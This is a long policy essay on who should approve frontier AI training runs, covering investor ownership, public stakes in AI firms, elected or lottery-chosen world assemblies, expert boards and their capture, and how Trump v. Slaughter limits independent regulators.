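4. They work under a government's rules for responsible AI, or in partnership with that government.
5. States add international agreements wherever these are desirable and feasible.

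The model could have one company or several. If there is one, the host government might help it buy its competitors and restrict other developers' access to chips. Bostrom takes no position on which version is better. He thinks the present system is already fairly close to his model, so much of his argument is against nationalisation.

### Who would have the votes

Owning shares doesn't necessarily bring much influence, because some shares can carry more votes than others. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, in which those with 1,000 votes might go to founders and other key parties. If 0.1% of a company's shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the holders of that 0.1% could outvote all the other shareholders. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrations and that votes, like shares, should ideally be widely held.

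Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 provides a real test. The sale brought the company about $117 billion, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, but the buyers got little control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the arrangement:

| Class | Main holders | Power |
|---|---|---|
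| A | Public investors and the founders | 49.9% of votes on general matters |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | No vote, except where the law requires one |

A fifth class of shares gives employees votes on a few matters. Each founder's Class A shares add about 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so the seven founders together have about 61%. But the trust chooses most of the directors, and in October it had four trustees and an empty fifth seat. A dangerous training run at Anthropic would therefore come before a board mostly chosen by four people.

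Taken literally, Sanders's bill would make Anthropic issue a second Class T share to the public fund. The trust and the commission would then have one share each, and if they disagreed, neither could elect the board majority that Class T shareholders choose.

Bostrom concedes that rich people own most of the world's shares, but argues that nationalisation would distribute control even more unequally. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He puts it at 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. For an American government project it would be about 0.96, even if every American had an equal say, because 95.8% of the world's people would have none.

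That comparison assumes that votes follow shares. Suppose instead that seven founders control 50.1% of the votes, as at Anthropic, and investors hold the rest with a Gini coefficient of 0.91. The coefficient for votes is then

1 − 0.499 × (1 − 0.91) ≈ 0.955

which is practically the same as for the government project. Bostrom's argument is reasonable for profits, but for control it depends on founders giving up their special shares.

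Many ordinary investors also leave their votes to others. Bostrom notes that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies. He compares the managers to elected representatives, but savers don't elect them, and few would choose a pension fund for its views on AI training runs.

### Compared with Manhattan, CERN and Intelsat

Bostrom compares his Open Global Investment model with realistic alternatives rather than with an ideal world government. One alternative, a new Manhattan Project, would need enormous public funding and could escape democratic control even at home. Vice-President Harry Truman didn't know about the original until after President Roosevelt died. Under Open Global Investment, a training run would need the consent of both the company and the host government, which Bostrom describes as a kind of dual veto.

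He expects a "CERN for AGI" to be fairer to other countries but slow to set up, and vulnerable to spies because its staff would come from many states. An "Intelsat for AGI" would be closer to his own model, since members would vote in proportion to their investment. He prefers to also admit private investors, partly because politically powerful investors would resist an American attempt to seize the project. He acknowledges that governments might see an Intelsat as more legitimate, and that it could let other countries avoid American tax on their profits.

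Setting up a company is quicker than negotiating a treaty, but a foreign government that bought ordinary shares would have no guaranteed vote on important decisions. MacAskill's Intelsat plan at least lists decisions that the allies could block together. Bostrom would encourage even rivals such as China to buy shares, up to perhaps 20% of the company. A US review committee can already block such purchases or restrict foreign investors' voting rights, so China would need special permission to get any real influence.

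### A dangerous and profitable run

Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion, about what Anthropic expected before its listing, and a new training run would add $200 billion to that. If the run ends in disaster, the shares become worthless and the world suffers $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year's output. Investors who care only about these shares gain on average if the probability of disaster, p, satisfies

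(1 − p) × 200 > p × 1,500

which means any risk below about 12%. They can ignore most of the damage because they can't lose more than they invested.

| Who decides | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Investors who count only their shares | 12% |
| A US public fund with half the shares, which also counts damage to Americans | 0.37% |
| Countries that own the company in proportion to their economies and count all their own damage | 0.20% |

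The second row assumes that Americans bear 26% of the damage, equal to their share of world output. A national fund would be far more careful than private investors, but would still accept nearly twice the risk that is best for the world, because most of the damage would fall on foreigners. Wide international ownership could correct this. Bostrom expects shareholders in an AGI company to care about more than profit, and the third row supports that expectation if governments hold the votes.

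In this example, though, a country that owned no shares would accept no risk, and selling it shares would give it a reason to accept some. Bostrom wants powerful investors to defend the company against seizure, but they might defend it just as hard against a justified halt.

American law gives boards considerable freedom to consider things other than immediate profit, and a public benefit corporation must balance several interests. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how a board balances those interests, so an outsider endangered by a training run could not sue on those grounds.

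Sanders's bill goes further by letting its public directors put public safety ahead of profit without being sued for it. But the bill also gives them four other goals, including worker welfare and the company's solvency, and doesn't rank the goals, so a director could justify voting either way. El-Sayed's rule against sacrificing public safety for profit is clearer, although it doesn't specify how much risk is too much.

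Directors can demand internal test results that an outsider might never see, but they rely heavily on executives to explain them. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* identifies the two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee as the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. El-Sayed sensibly adds an independent agency to test models before release, but those tests would come too late to inform a vote on whether to start a training run. Ordinary shareholders know much less than directors. They usually meet once a year, and a 90-day run could start and finish between meetings. Voters would be in a similar position under Sanders's bill, which requires the commission to publish its votes every quarter but protects the companies' confidential information.

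If one company's board refused to train a model, a rival might train it instead. El-Sayed's plan would give every American frontier AI company a public majority on its board, but each board would still have to worry about what the others would do. Bostrom accepts that competition weakens any one company's restraint, and the single-company version of his model would solve this within the United States. Neither plan binds China, but El-Sayed also calls for a treaty with the authority to pause dangerous development, and Bostrom thinks owning shares might make rivals race slightly less hard.

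The host government could override the board under both plans. Bostrom would let it forbid unsafe products, or even halt work on stronger models until they met safety standards. He would also have the government promise not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes. The power to halt work could conflict with these promises, because a halt of several years might cost investors almost as much as a seizure, and investors would surely argue this in court.

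Other governments could only restrict sales at home, apply diplomatic pressure or seize data centers on their own soil. To protect against an American seizure, Bostrom suggests giving a group of countries cryptographic keys that would let two-thirds of them together stop the data centers. If the treaty also allowed the countries to use the keys against a dangerous training run, the keys, rather than their shares, would give them a real veto.

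### Politicians as owners

Public ownership makes the government both the owner and the regulator. Senator Angus King, in Chalfant (2026), *Debatable*, calls this a built-in conflict of interest, because a rule that made AI safer could reduce the value of the government's own shares. The government already has a smaller interest of this kind, since it takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. With half the shares as well, its claim on profits would rise to

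0.21 + 0.5 × 0.79 ≈ 60%

Separating the commission from the safety regulator would help, but Congress would be spending the dividends and would oversee both.

The law professor Ilya Somin argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that Sanders's bill takes property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids, and gives the government dangerous control over a vital industry. But the bill calls the transfer a tax, and courts rarely treat taxes as seizures of property. The Congressional Research Service says the bill could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50% stake in AI companies* (2026).

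Private ownership doesn't prevent politicians from influencing a company's board, however. In November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after dismissing him over alleged misconduct. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reports that the board allegedly did so under intense White House lobbying, although the government held no stake in Nvidia. A commission with fixed terms and published votes would at least be more open than private lobbying. It might not be more independent, because a president whose party led both chambers could choose most of its members from friendly lists.

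### Public ownership without public control

Some socialists think these plans don't go far enough. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* argues that the debate has focused on who should own the companies and largely ignored who would make the decisions, and how. It points out that even President Trump has favoured large government stakes, and says that nationalisation alone would deepen AI's worst harms under his administration. It also cites Cecilia Rikap, who argues that ownership isn't the same as control and that an American takeover would be unjust to the rest of the world, whose data also helped train the models.

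The public's indirect control is a serious problem for Sanders's bill. Americans would own half of each company, but they could influence a training run only through Congress, the President, seven commissioners and the directors those commissioners chose. The directors would then depend on the company's staff for information. El-Sayed's plan could shorten this chain if voters elected the directors, but it also allows officials to appoint them all.

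One argument for public ownership is that voters can eventually replace a bad government but can't replace Anthropic's founders. However, elections may come too late to affect a decision about one training run.

Jacobin would give people a say over AI according to how deeply it affects them. Workers would therefore have a large role in decisions about jobs. A training run that could cause a global disaster affects everybody, so the same principle would give a say to people in every country, whether through elected representatives or citizens chosen by lot.

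## Elected representatives and citizens chosen by lot

In a 2016 profile in The New Yorker, Sam Altman said OpenAI was working on a plan to let people across much of the world elect the members of a new governing board. Marcus recalls in *Sam Altman, then and now* that Altman's reason was that, as an outsider, he would want to know why the people at OpenAI got to decide what happened to him.

OpenAI never held the election. By 2023, according to The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King*, Altman was instead suggesting that major governments and trusted international institutions write a document saying what AI systems should and shouldn't do, for developers to follow. In *Governance of superintelligence*, published in May of that year, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever (2023) wrote that people everywhere should democratically decide the limits and default behaviour of AI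 systems, but admitted that they didn't know how to design such a process. They also thought that trying to stop the creation of superintelligence would be risky and difficult. On that view, the public would decide how the systems behave, but developers would still decide whether to build them.

### Dividing a hundred seats

An elected world board would need a rule for how many seats each country gets. Suppose it has 100 seats and approves large training runs by a two-thirds vote, so 67 members can approve a run and 34 can block one. Of the world's 8.3 billion people, about 1.47 billion live in India, 1.41 billion in China, 350 million in the United States and 400,000 in Iceland.

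| Country | Seats by population | Seats by square root of population | Equal seats for all 193 UN members |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 17.7 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| China | 17.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| United States | 4.2 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Iceland | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.5 |

The British scientist Lionel Penrose made a good argument for the square-root rule in 1946. If the n voters of a country choose between two options as if by tossing coins, the chance that one person's vote decides the national result is proportional to 1/√n. An Icelander is therefore about 61 times as likely as an Indian to decide how their own country votes. If each country casts all its votes as a bloc, the two people have equal influence when India has 61 times Iceland's weight, rather than the 3,700 times that its population would give it. The argument fails if a country's members split along party lines, as elected politicians usually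 do. Seats in proportion to population would then be fairer.

The three rules for allocating seats differ mainly in who could block a training run in Texas. With seats by population, India and China together would have 35 seats after rounding, enough to block any American run. With seats by the square root of population, blocking one would take about 20 of the most populous countries outside the United States. With equal seats, any 65 countries could block a run, and the 65 smallest have about 1% of the world's people. Under all three rules, the United States would be far from able to approve or block a run alone, despite having most of the world's AI compute, so its government would almost certainly refuse to take part.

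China and many other countries have no competitive national elections, so in practice their governments would choose their members of the board. It would then partly represent governments, even if its founders intended otherwise.

Drawing members by lot would avoid elections. A random sample of 100 people worldwide would on average include the same 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and 4 Americans, but would have a 1.4% chance of including no Americans. Organisers can prevent that by holding a separate draw in each region. They would still need each government's permission to contact its citizens, and some confidence that the government would not harass those citizens afterwards.

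### How much power to hand over

A company can consult the public without giving up any control. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, separate five roles that a democratic process can take over from whoever now holds the power: informing a decision, specifying it in a form ready to carry out, making it binding, triggering the process automatically, and "metagovernance", which means deciding when and how the public decides. Each role adds a level to their scale, which they modelled on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. Their own example is a set of rules on persuasion by AI. Applied to the start of a training run, the levels would look like this:

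| Level | Role the public gains | What happens before a large run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company decides alone |
| 1 | Informing | The company may ask an assembly for advice, and interprets it as it likes |
| 2 | Specifying | The assembly writes a decision, which stands unless the company vetoes or amends it by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Binding | The company cannot veto the decision, but chooses whether to ask for one |
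| 4 | Initiating | Every run above a set size goes to the assembly automatically |
| 5 | Metagovernance | The public also decides which runs need a vote and how to hold it |

Level 3 gives much less control over a dangerous run than it seems to, because a company that expected a refusal would not ask. Level 4 prevents this, but its trigger would probably be a compute threshold, which becomes less effective as algorithms improve. The public would therefore also need the power to lower the threshold, which is part of level 5.

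Ovadya and colleagues use the levels to measure how much power a process has, and they assess its quality separately. They place the binding decisions that Meta's Oversight Board makes on individual Facebook posts at level 4, although the board was not designed to represent Facebook's users. They warn against making a process binding if its members are badly informed, unrepresentative or easy to manipulate.

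They leave open which decisions the public should make, but they think the case for asking the public is stronger when a decision harms outsiders, when those people can't opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort of asking them. A decision to start a training run that might cause a global disaster meets all of these conditions far more clearly than a decision about a chatbot's tone.

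Approving the start of a run would still leave most technical choices to the company. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining conflicting preferences into one decision. They look for the points where the public could take part, including whether to build a system at all, which data, labels and network design to use, and what goal to train for. They argue that meaningful control requires attention to every point, and suggest deliberation or expert intermediaries because few of the people affected know much about machine learning.

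Bachmann and colleagues treat the decision to build, which is the closest to approving a training run, as permission for a particular use. That works for a system that screens job applicants, but a frontier model has no particular use when training begins, and its developers can't fully predict its abilities. Voters would have to judge the risk of training the model rather than a proposed use.

### What the companies have tried

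OpenAI's main experiment began in May 2023, when it offered ten grants of $100,000 for democratic ways to set rules for AI. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. The winners built tools such as video deliberation and a chatbot that helped people put their values into words. One team's guidelines, including some on vaccine information, each won over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike.

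Many teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most had serious difficulty reaching people with poor internet access. A world vote held through an app would probably have the same recruitment problems.

The programme covered only how models behave, as SiliconANGLE (2023) noted at its launch. OpenAI then set up a team to build public input into its models. Hélène Landemore, a Yale political theorist who advised the programme, says in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the programme never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

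Anthropic went a little further in 2023, when it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose and rate principles for a model to follow. Staff removed duplicates, reworded some principles and trained a research model on the result. Landemore reports that this model was less biased in some areas than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. Ovadya and colleagues say that one clause ended up in a model that customers used, and rate the exercise as arguably level 1.

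The Odyssean Institute, which is developing its own deliberation method, thinks the participants knew too little about the task, citing contributions such as "AI should be more convenient". This is a fair criticism of the briefing, and it would matter much more if the subject were the safety of a training run. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its models, which a small internal team had written with advice from outside experts and from the model itself.

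Meta has consulted more people. In 2022 nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss harassment in its virtual-reality service. In 2023 and 2024 the company held two forums on generative AI with more than 1,000 people each. These forums were also only advisory.

### Citizens' assemblies in 2025 and 2026

A citizens' assembly gives a small group more time and better information than an online consultation can. One met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, and EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the organisers chose its members. They wrote to 7,000 randomly selected residents. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 were willing to attend for four days. The organisers then chose 40 by weighted draw to match the population as closely as possible by age, sex, education and political views.

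The weighting helped by reducing the share of university graduates from 49% of the volunteers to 38% of the final group. It couldn't correct for everything. Only 2.5% of those invited had volunteered, and people who give up two weekends to discuss AI may differ from other people in ways that questionnaires don't measure.

The members heard from experts and politicians, chose five issues and approved 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a label for human-made work and a tax on providers whose AI destroys jobs. They worried that AI was developing too fast for politics to keep up, and they wanted to limit AI's power to make decisions on its own. All 20 proposals were advisory, and none would require anyone's consent to a training run.

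In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents chosen by lot spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. A panel of about 150 EU citizens gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democratic resilience, and The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* lists AI as one of several topics the panel discussed.

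None of these exercises, whether run by companies or public bodies, had binding power over a developer, and their members were never asked to decide whether to approve a training run. The exercises show that ordinary people can produce sensible policy on AI in a few days, but they are weak evidence that such people could judge a safety case.

A small assembly can also misrepresent the public by chance. Suppose 45% of the public would support a training run after hearing the evidence. A random group of 40 would contain a majority in favour about 21% of the time, and a group of 100 about 13% of the time. With 1,000 members the chance falls below 0.1%, but a thousand people can't easily deliberate together. Requiring a supermajority would also prevent most of these accidental approvals.

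Citizens' assemblies are also slow. The EU panel took three months, about as long as the hypothetical 90-day run in the first section. Convening an assembly after each developer applied would delay every run by weeks or months, so a standing body would be more practical. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a recommendation that the UK government create one, though in an advisory role.

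### What the polls measure

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, the Los Angeles Times reported in October (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast". About eight in ten adults thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

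People agree much less about who should act. About four in ten trusted neither party on AI. In December 2025 Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found that eight in ten registered voters wanted a careful approach, but 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In the Swiss survey only 7% gave international organisations the main responsibility, which is discouraging for proposals to create a world board.

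An opinion about the pace of AI is also different from a decision on a particular training run. Suppose three voters consider three proposed runs, A, B and C. The first would stop only A, the second only B and the third only C. All three think AI is moving too fast, yet each run passes by two votes to one. A majority that favors slowing down can therefore approve every proposed run, unless voters are also asked how many runs to allow.

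The poll's respondents also had different reasons. One truck driver worried mainly about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He might well accept a huge training run for a medical model and object to a small one for a driving model. The poll question left out the training run's size, purpose and level of risk, and what rivals would do if it didn't happen.

Opinions may also change as people learn more, and not necessarily towards caution. The Swiss participants left with a more favourable view of AI, on average, than they had on arrival. An assembly might therefore not vote for a halt, even though 64% of Americans want a slower pace.

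### Whether to put AI to a vote

In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the writer Andy Masley objects to much of the talk about democratic AI. He contrasts a pluralist democracy, which lets people with different values live side by side, with a "homogenizing" one, in which the majority imposes its values on everyone. His example is a town that votes on every new building. If 80% of the residents are Catholic and 10% are Muslim, the Muslims may never get permission for a mosque. Likewise, he says, if a quarter of people like a product, half hate it and a quarter don't care, those who hate it shouldn't be able to ban it.

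He also doubts that people who call for public control would like the results, since models that reflected the average American would be much more conservative. He quotes an interview with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, about Google's attempt at an outside ethics board. The board had nine members and could not block anything, and it collapsed within about a week because campaigners objected to one conservative member. A world assembly would include many people whose views would offend AI developers far more.

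This is a strong argument against letting a majority vote on what chatbots say or who may use them. It is much weaker against a vote on dangerous training runs, as Masley largely accepts. He compares AI's extreme risks to a neighbour owning nuclear weapons, and thinks people have a democratic right to demand interventions that he wouldn't consider for ordinary technology. Unlike the mosque, which does its neighbours no harm, a model that escaped control could kill people who had never used it. The difficult cases fall between these two. A majority that simply disliked AI could call every large run an extreme risk, so a fair law would have to allow a vote only on runs for which there was evidence of serious danger.

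Philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom the Odyssean Institute quotes, objects that participation takes a lot of resources. He would rather make existing government agencies more democratic. That would be quicker within one country, but it would do little for people abroad, who can't vote for the government that regulates the training run.

*How to Make AI Serve the Public*, by the campaign group One Project, proposes a Global AI Assembly in which citizens chosen by lot would set goals and limits, and an expert body would turn these into binding standards. Governments would enforce the standards, partly through their control of the chip supply. One Project argues that applying the same rules to every company would end the race to cut corners, and that people chosen by lot are hard to capture because they have no donors to please. It rejects putting AI policy to a popular vote.

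The argument about the race is persuasive, although it supports any binding rule, including one that experts or governments wrote. The precedents are weaker than One Project suggests. It describes the climate recommendations of France's citizens' convention as binding, but the French government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them. Ireland's assemblies on marriage and abortion advised the government, and changing the constitution required referendums. Members chosen by lot have no donors, but a company could still influence their vote indirectly by influencing the choice of experts who brief them.

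A milder scheme would use the government's buying power. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that 100 Americans chosen by lot select three model constitutions after a three-month briefing, and that developers adopt one of them to qualify for federal contracts. This would give citizens real influence over how models behave, but a developer could still train a model of any size and could decline the contracts.

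Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, call for a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of both laboratories and governments. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which any hunter can catch a hare alone but catching a stag takes all of them. Suppose slowing down together is worth 3 to each of six developers, racing is worth 1, and slowing down while somebody else races is worth 0. A developer should then slow down only if it thinks the chance that all five others will do so is more than one in three. If the others decide independently, each must be at least 80% likely to slow down. Moderate distrust is therefore enough to keep everyone racing, even though they would all prefer to slow down together.

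Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance more than force. Assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe, and evaluators who work for the laboratories can't fill that role. An assembly might help, because neither Washington nor Beijing would have to accept a pace set by the other. But the argument assumes that the players prefer a shared slowdown. A government that valued winning above everything would keep racing even if it fully trusted its rival, and the assembly would have no chips or inspectors to stop it.

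Landemore has also suggested a faster start, in which the companies' own chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and draft a global constitution from the answers. Online deliberation and then national and global assemblies would revise the draft. She concedes the constitution would have only moral force, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. She also cites an Economist investigation that found AI models often hold more extreme values than the average person. Using this process to govern training runs would raise a more basic problem, because the companies would be summarising the public's views on limits to their own business.

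*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes using assemblies to decide what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to judge afterwards whether officials acted properly. Assemblies are good at these tasks but badly suited to diagnosing a technical failure, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information. For emergencies, an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do.

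For training runs, this would mean that citizens choose the acceptable risk and experts decide whether a run is below it. Hastings-Woodhouse's expert board would then no longer have to make the political choice implicit in its job. But suppose the assembly allows a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, and the experts' estimates for a proposed run range from one in 10,000 to one in ten. The outcome then depends on whose estimate is used, so the citizens would also need a say in choosing the experts.

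## Who should select the approvers

The seven designs described so far would put very different people in charge of training runs.

| Design | Who selects the approvers | Who can remove them | What they know best | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert board | The President, with the Senate's consent | The President, after a 2026 court ruling | AI safety | The President and Congress |
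| Intelsat for AGI | Member governments | Each government, for its own representative | National interests | Governments, mainly Washington |
| US–China agreement | The two governments | The same two governments | Intelligence and inspectors' reports | Washington and Beijing |
| Licensing agency | National governments, in most versions | Usually unspecified | Developers' safety plans and test results | Governments |
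| Chips that need signatures | Unspecified | Unspecified | Depends on the three bodies | Unspecified |
| Company directors | Voters, officials or shareholders | Usually whoever selected them | The company's business | The company's owners, or the public |
| Citizens' assembly | A lottery | Nobody, during their term | Their own values and circumstances | Nobody |

The people who know most about a training run tend to be the least independent of the company that wants it. Company directors, for example, are chosen by the owners. Citizens chosen by lot have no such ties, but they need someone to explain the safety case to them. Many of the independent experts who could serve as a compromise have worked for an AI company or may want to.

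In most of these designs, whoever selects the approvers can also remove them. That gives one government or one group of owners influence before and after a vote. If a proposal does not specify who selects the approvers, nobody can tell who would really control training.

### Which experts?

A board of nuclear engineers can draw on decades of reactor accidents and near misses, but AI researchers have no such record for catastrophes and disagree enormously about how likely one is. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers that MIRI's paper cites, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, but it was 10% when the question mentioned losing control of AI. Because the estimate doubled with the wording, it is a weak basis for a safety limit.

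Another group of experts can give a very different answer. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. The two groups argued for months, but their estimates barely moved closer. The superforecasters had better records, but those records came from questions settled within a few years and may be a poor guide to their accuracy on this one.

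Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that there is little scientific consensus on how hard it will be to align powerful AI. She quotes Anthropic's view that it could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. The company's chief executive, Amodei, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. A President could therefore appoint nine respected, qualified experts who would approve almost anything, or nine who would approve almost nothing.

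Suppose that 80% of engineers at AI companies would approve a certain training run, but only 30% of academics who study loss of control would. The board has nine members who vote independently, and the run needs six votes to proceed.

| Engineers | Academics | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 91% |
| 6 | 3 | 58% |
| 3 | 6 | 16% |
| 0 | 9 | 2.5% |

The run is the same in every row. The approval rates match those for safe and unsafe runs in the earlier nine-member example, so choosing between engineers and academics affects the result as much as the run's safety did there. A stricter voting rule does little to correct this. If approval required seven votes, a board of nine engineers would still approve the run 74% of the time.

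In practice, an expert's employer is an imperfect guide to how they would vote. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Its signatories include 1,171 people who work at frontier AI companies, among them OpenAI's chief scientist. People who want the ability to slow down might still approve a particular training run, but a selector who assumed that company engineers would always vote yes could be quite wrong. A determined selector would look at previous votes, public statements and private conversations, which would be better guides than employer.

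A lottery among qualified experts would take away that discretion. ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, lists "jury duty for AI researchers" among the ideas in its September discussion of oversight. The run in the example would pass 36% of the time if the list of eligible people had equal numbers of engineers and academics, and 83% of the time if nine-tenths of them were engineers. Whoever decided which people were qualified would then have the power to settle the vote. But that decision is public and general, and it is harder to tailor to one training run than an appointment is.

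### How approvers come to depend on companies

Even fairly selected approvers can come to serve the companies they regulate. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes this as one of the two main sceptical responses to Amodei's call for a slower pace. One approval may be worth billions of dollars to a company, while each member of the public gains only a little from a refusal, so the company will work much harder to influence the decision.

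A company can influence the approval of its own model without bribing anyone if the regulator relies on the company's staff. In June 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he used the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his example. The FAA has long had too few staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees certify parts of the design on its behalf. Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX, and FAA officials had incomplete knowledge of the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. An AI regulator would also be tempted to rely on company staff, because they would know the model far better than the regulator's own officials did.

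Companies could also influence approvers by offering them jobs. In 2010 the US Interior Department's inspector general reported that a government inspector had examined four offshore platforms while negotiating for a job with the company that owned them. The temptation could be greater in AI, since the companies employ so many of the people who can judge a frontier model. A ban on such moves, like the one in El-Sayed's plan, would remove the temptation but also put off good candidates who have no other obvious place to work.

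Capturing a few members can greatly change which runs are approved. In the nine-member example, one member who always votes yes would raise the share of unsafe runs approved from 2.5% to 5.8%, and three such members would raise it to 26%. Capture by opponents of AI would be just as damaging, because three members who always vote no would reduce the share of safe runs approved from 91% to 26%.

A long term with no reappointment would help, because members would have no reason to please the person who appointed them. It would help much less if that person could dismiss them.

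### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The law that created the FTC allowed a President to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump cited none of these. He told the two that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

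The Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) holds that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, so he must be able to dismiss at will the officials who exercise it. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 ruling that had protected FTC commissioners and, by extension, members of dozens of similar bodies from such dismissal.

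An independent training board would almost certainly fall under this ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the Court as saying that an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". Refusing OpenAI permission to train a model would clearly fit that description. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board would restrain a government project instead of private companies, but it would probably be even harder to defend in court because it could overrule the President within his own branch.

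The Court left room for bodies that exercise no executive power, so the members of a panel that only gave advice might keep their protection from removal. Such a panel couldn't stop a training run, though. The outcome is less certain for Sanders's commission. Its members would have almost the same protection as the FTC's, but its lawyers could argue that casting shareholder votes is different from enforcing the law against a company.

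AI regulators probably can't use the exception made for the Federal Reserve. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court sided with a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss, because the administration hadn't let her argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The Congressional Research Service reports that the Court upheld the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which goes back to the first national banks. A new AI board would have no such tradition. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor asks why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

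Congress might instead let a department head appoint the board's members, because older cases allowed limits on the removal of some lower-ranking officials. The Congressional Research Service considers it an open question whether Congress can still impose such limits. *A President Unbound*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that the Court effectively overruled other removal cases along with *Humphrey's Executor*. Even if the limits are valid, lower-ranking officials have little independence because they work under a superior who answers to the President.

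The case for the ruling is reasonable. The majority argues that officials must answer to the President so that the President can answer to voters. Without that link, a board member who blocked useful models out of prejudice or spite would be very hard to remove. But the argument is weakest when the President himself wants a risky training run to go ahead, which is the situation a training board most needs to withstand.

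### Voting rules that survive a dismissal

Congress can still write the board's voting rules, but a President who can dismiss members could get around a two-thirds requirement that counts only the members voting. Suppose five of nine members support a run and four oppose it. The run fails, but if the President dismisses the four opponents, the remaining five can approve it unanimously. Something similar happened at the FTC, which had two commissioners from each party until Trump dismissed both Democrats.

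If the law instead requires six votes regardless of how many seats are filled, the President must do more than dismiss opponents. The President also needs a new member who will vote yes, and the Senate can refuse to confirm one. The Congressional Research Service lists supermajority rules and quorums (a minimum number of members present) among the tools Congress still has, and notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned such general procedural rules. It warns that these rules may make an agency slow or unable to act.

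That paralysis would be a safeguard only if a run needed the board's approval to start. If the board had to vote to halt a run, a President could protect the run by dismissing the board's members, and a quorum rule would make this easier. Even if runs needed approval, a President could stop all new training by dismissing four members and refusing to replace them. A board would therefore probably be much better at slowing a President who is eager to train than at restraining one who wants to block training.

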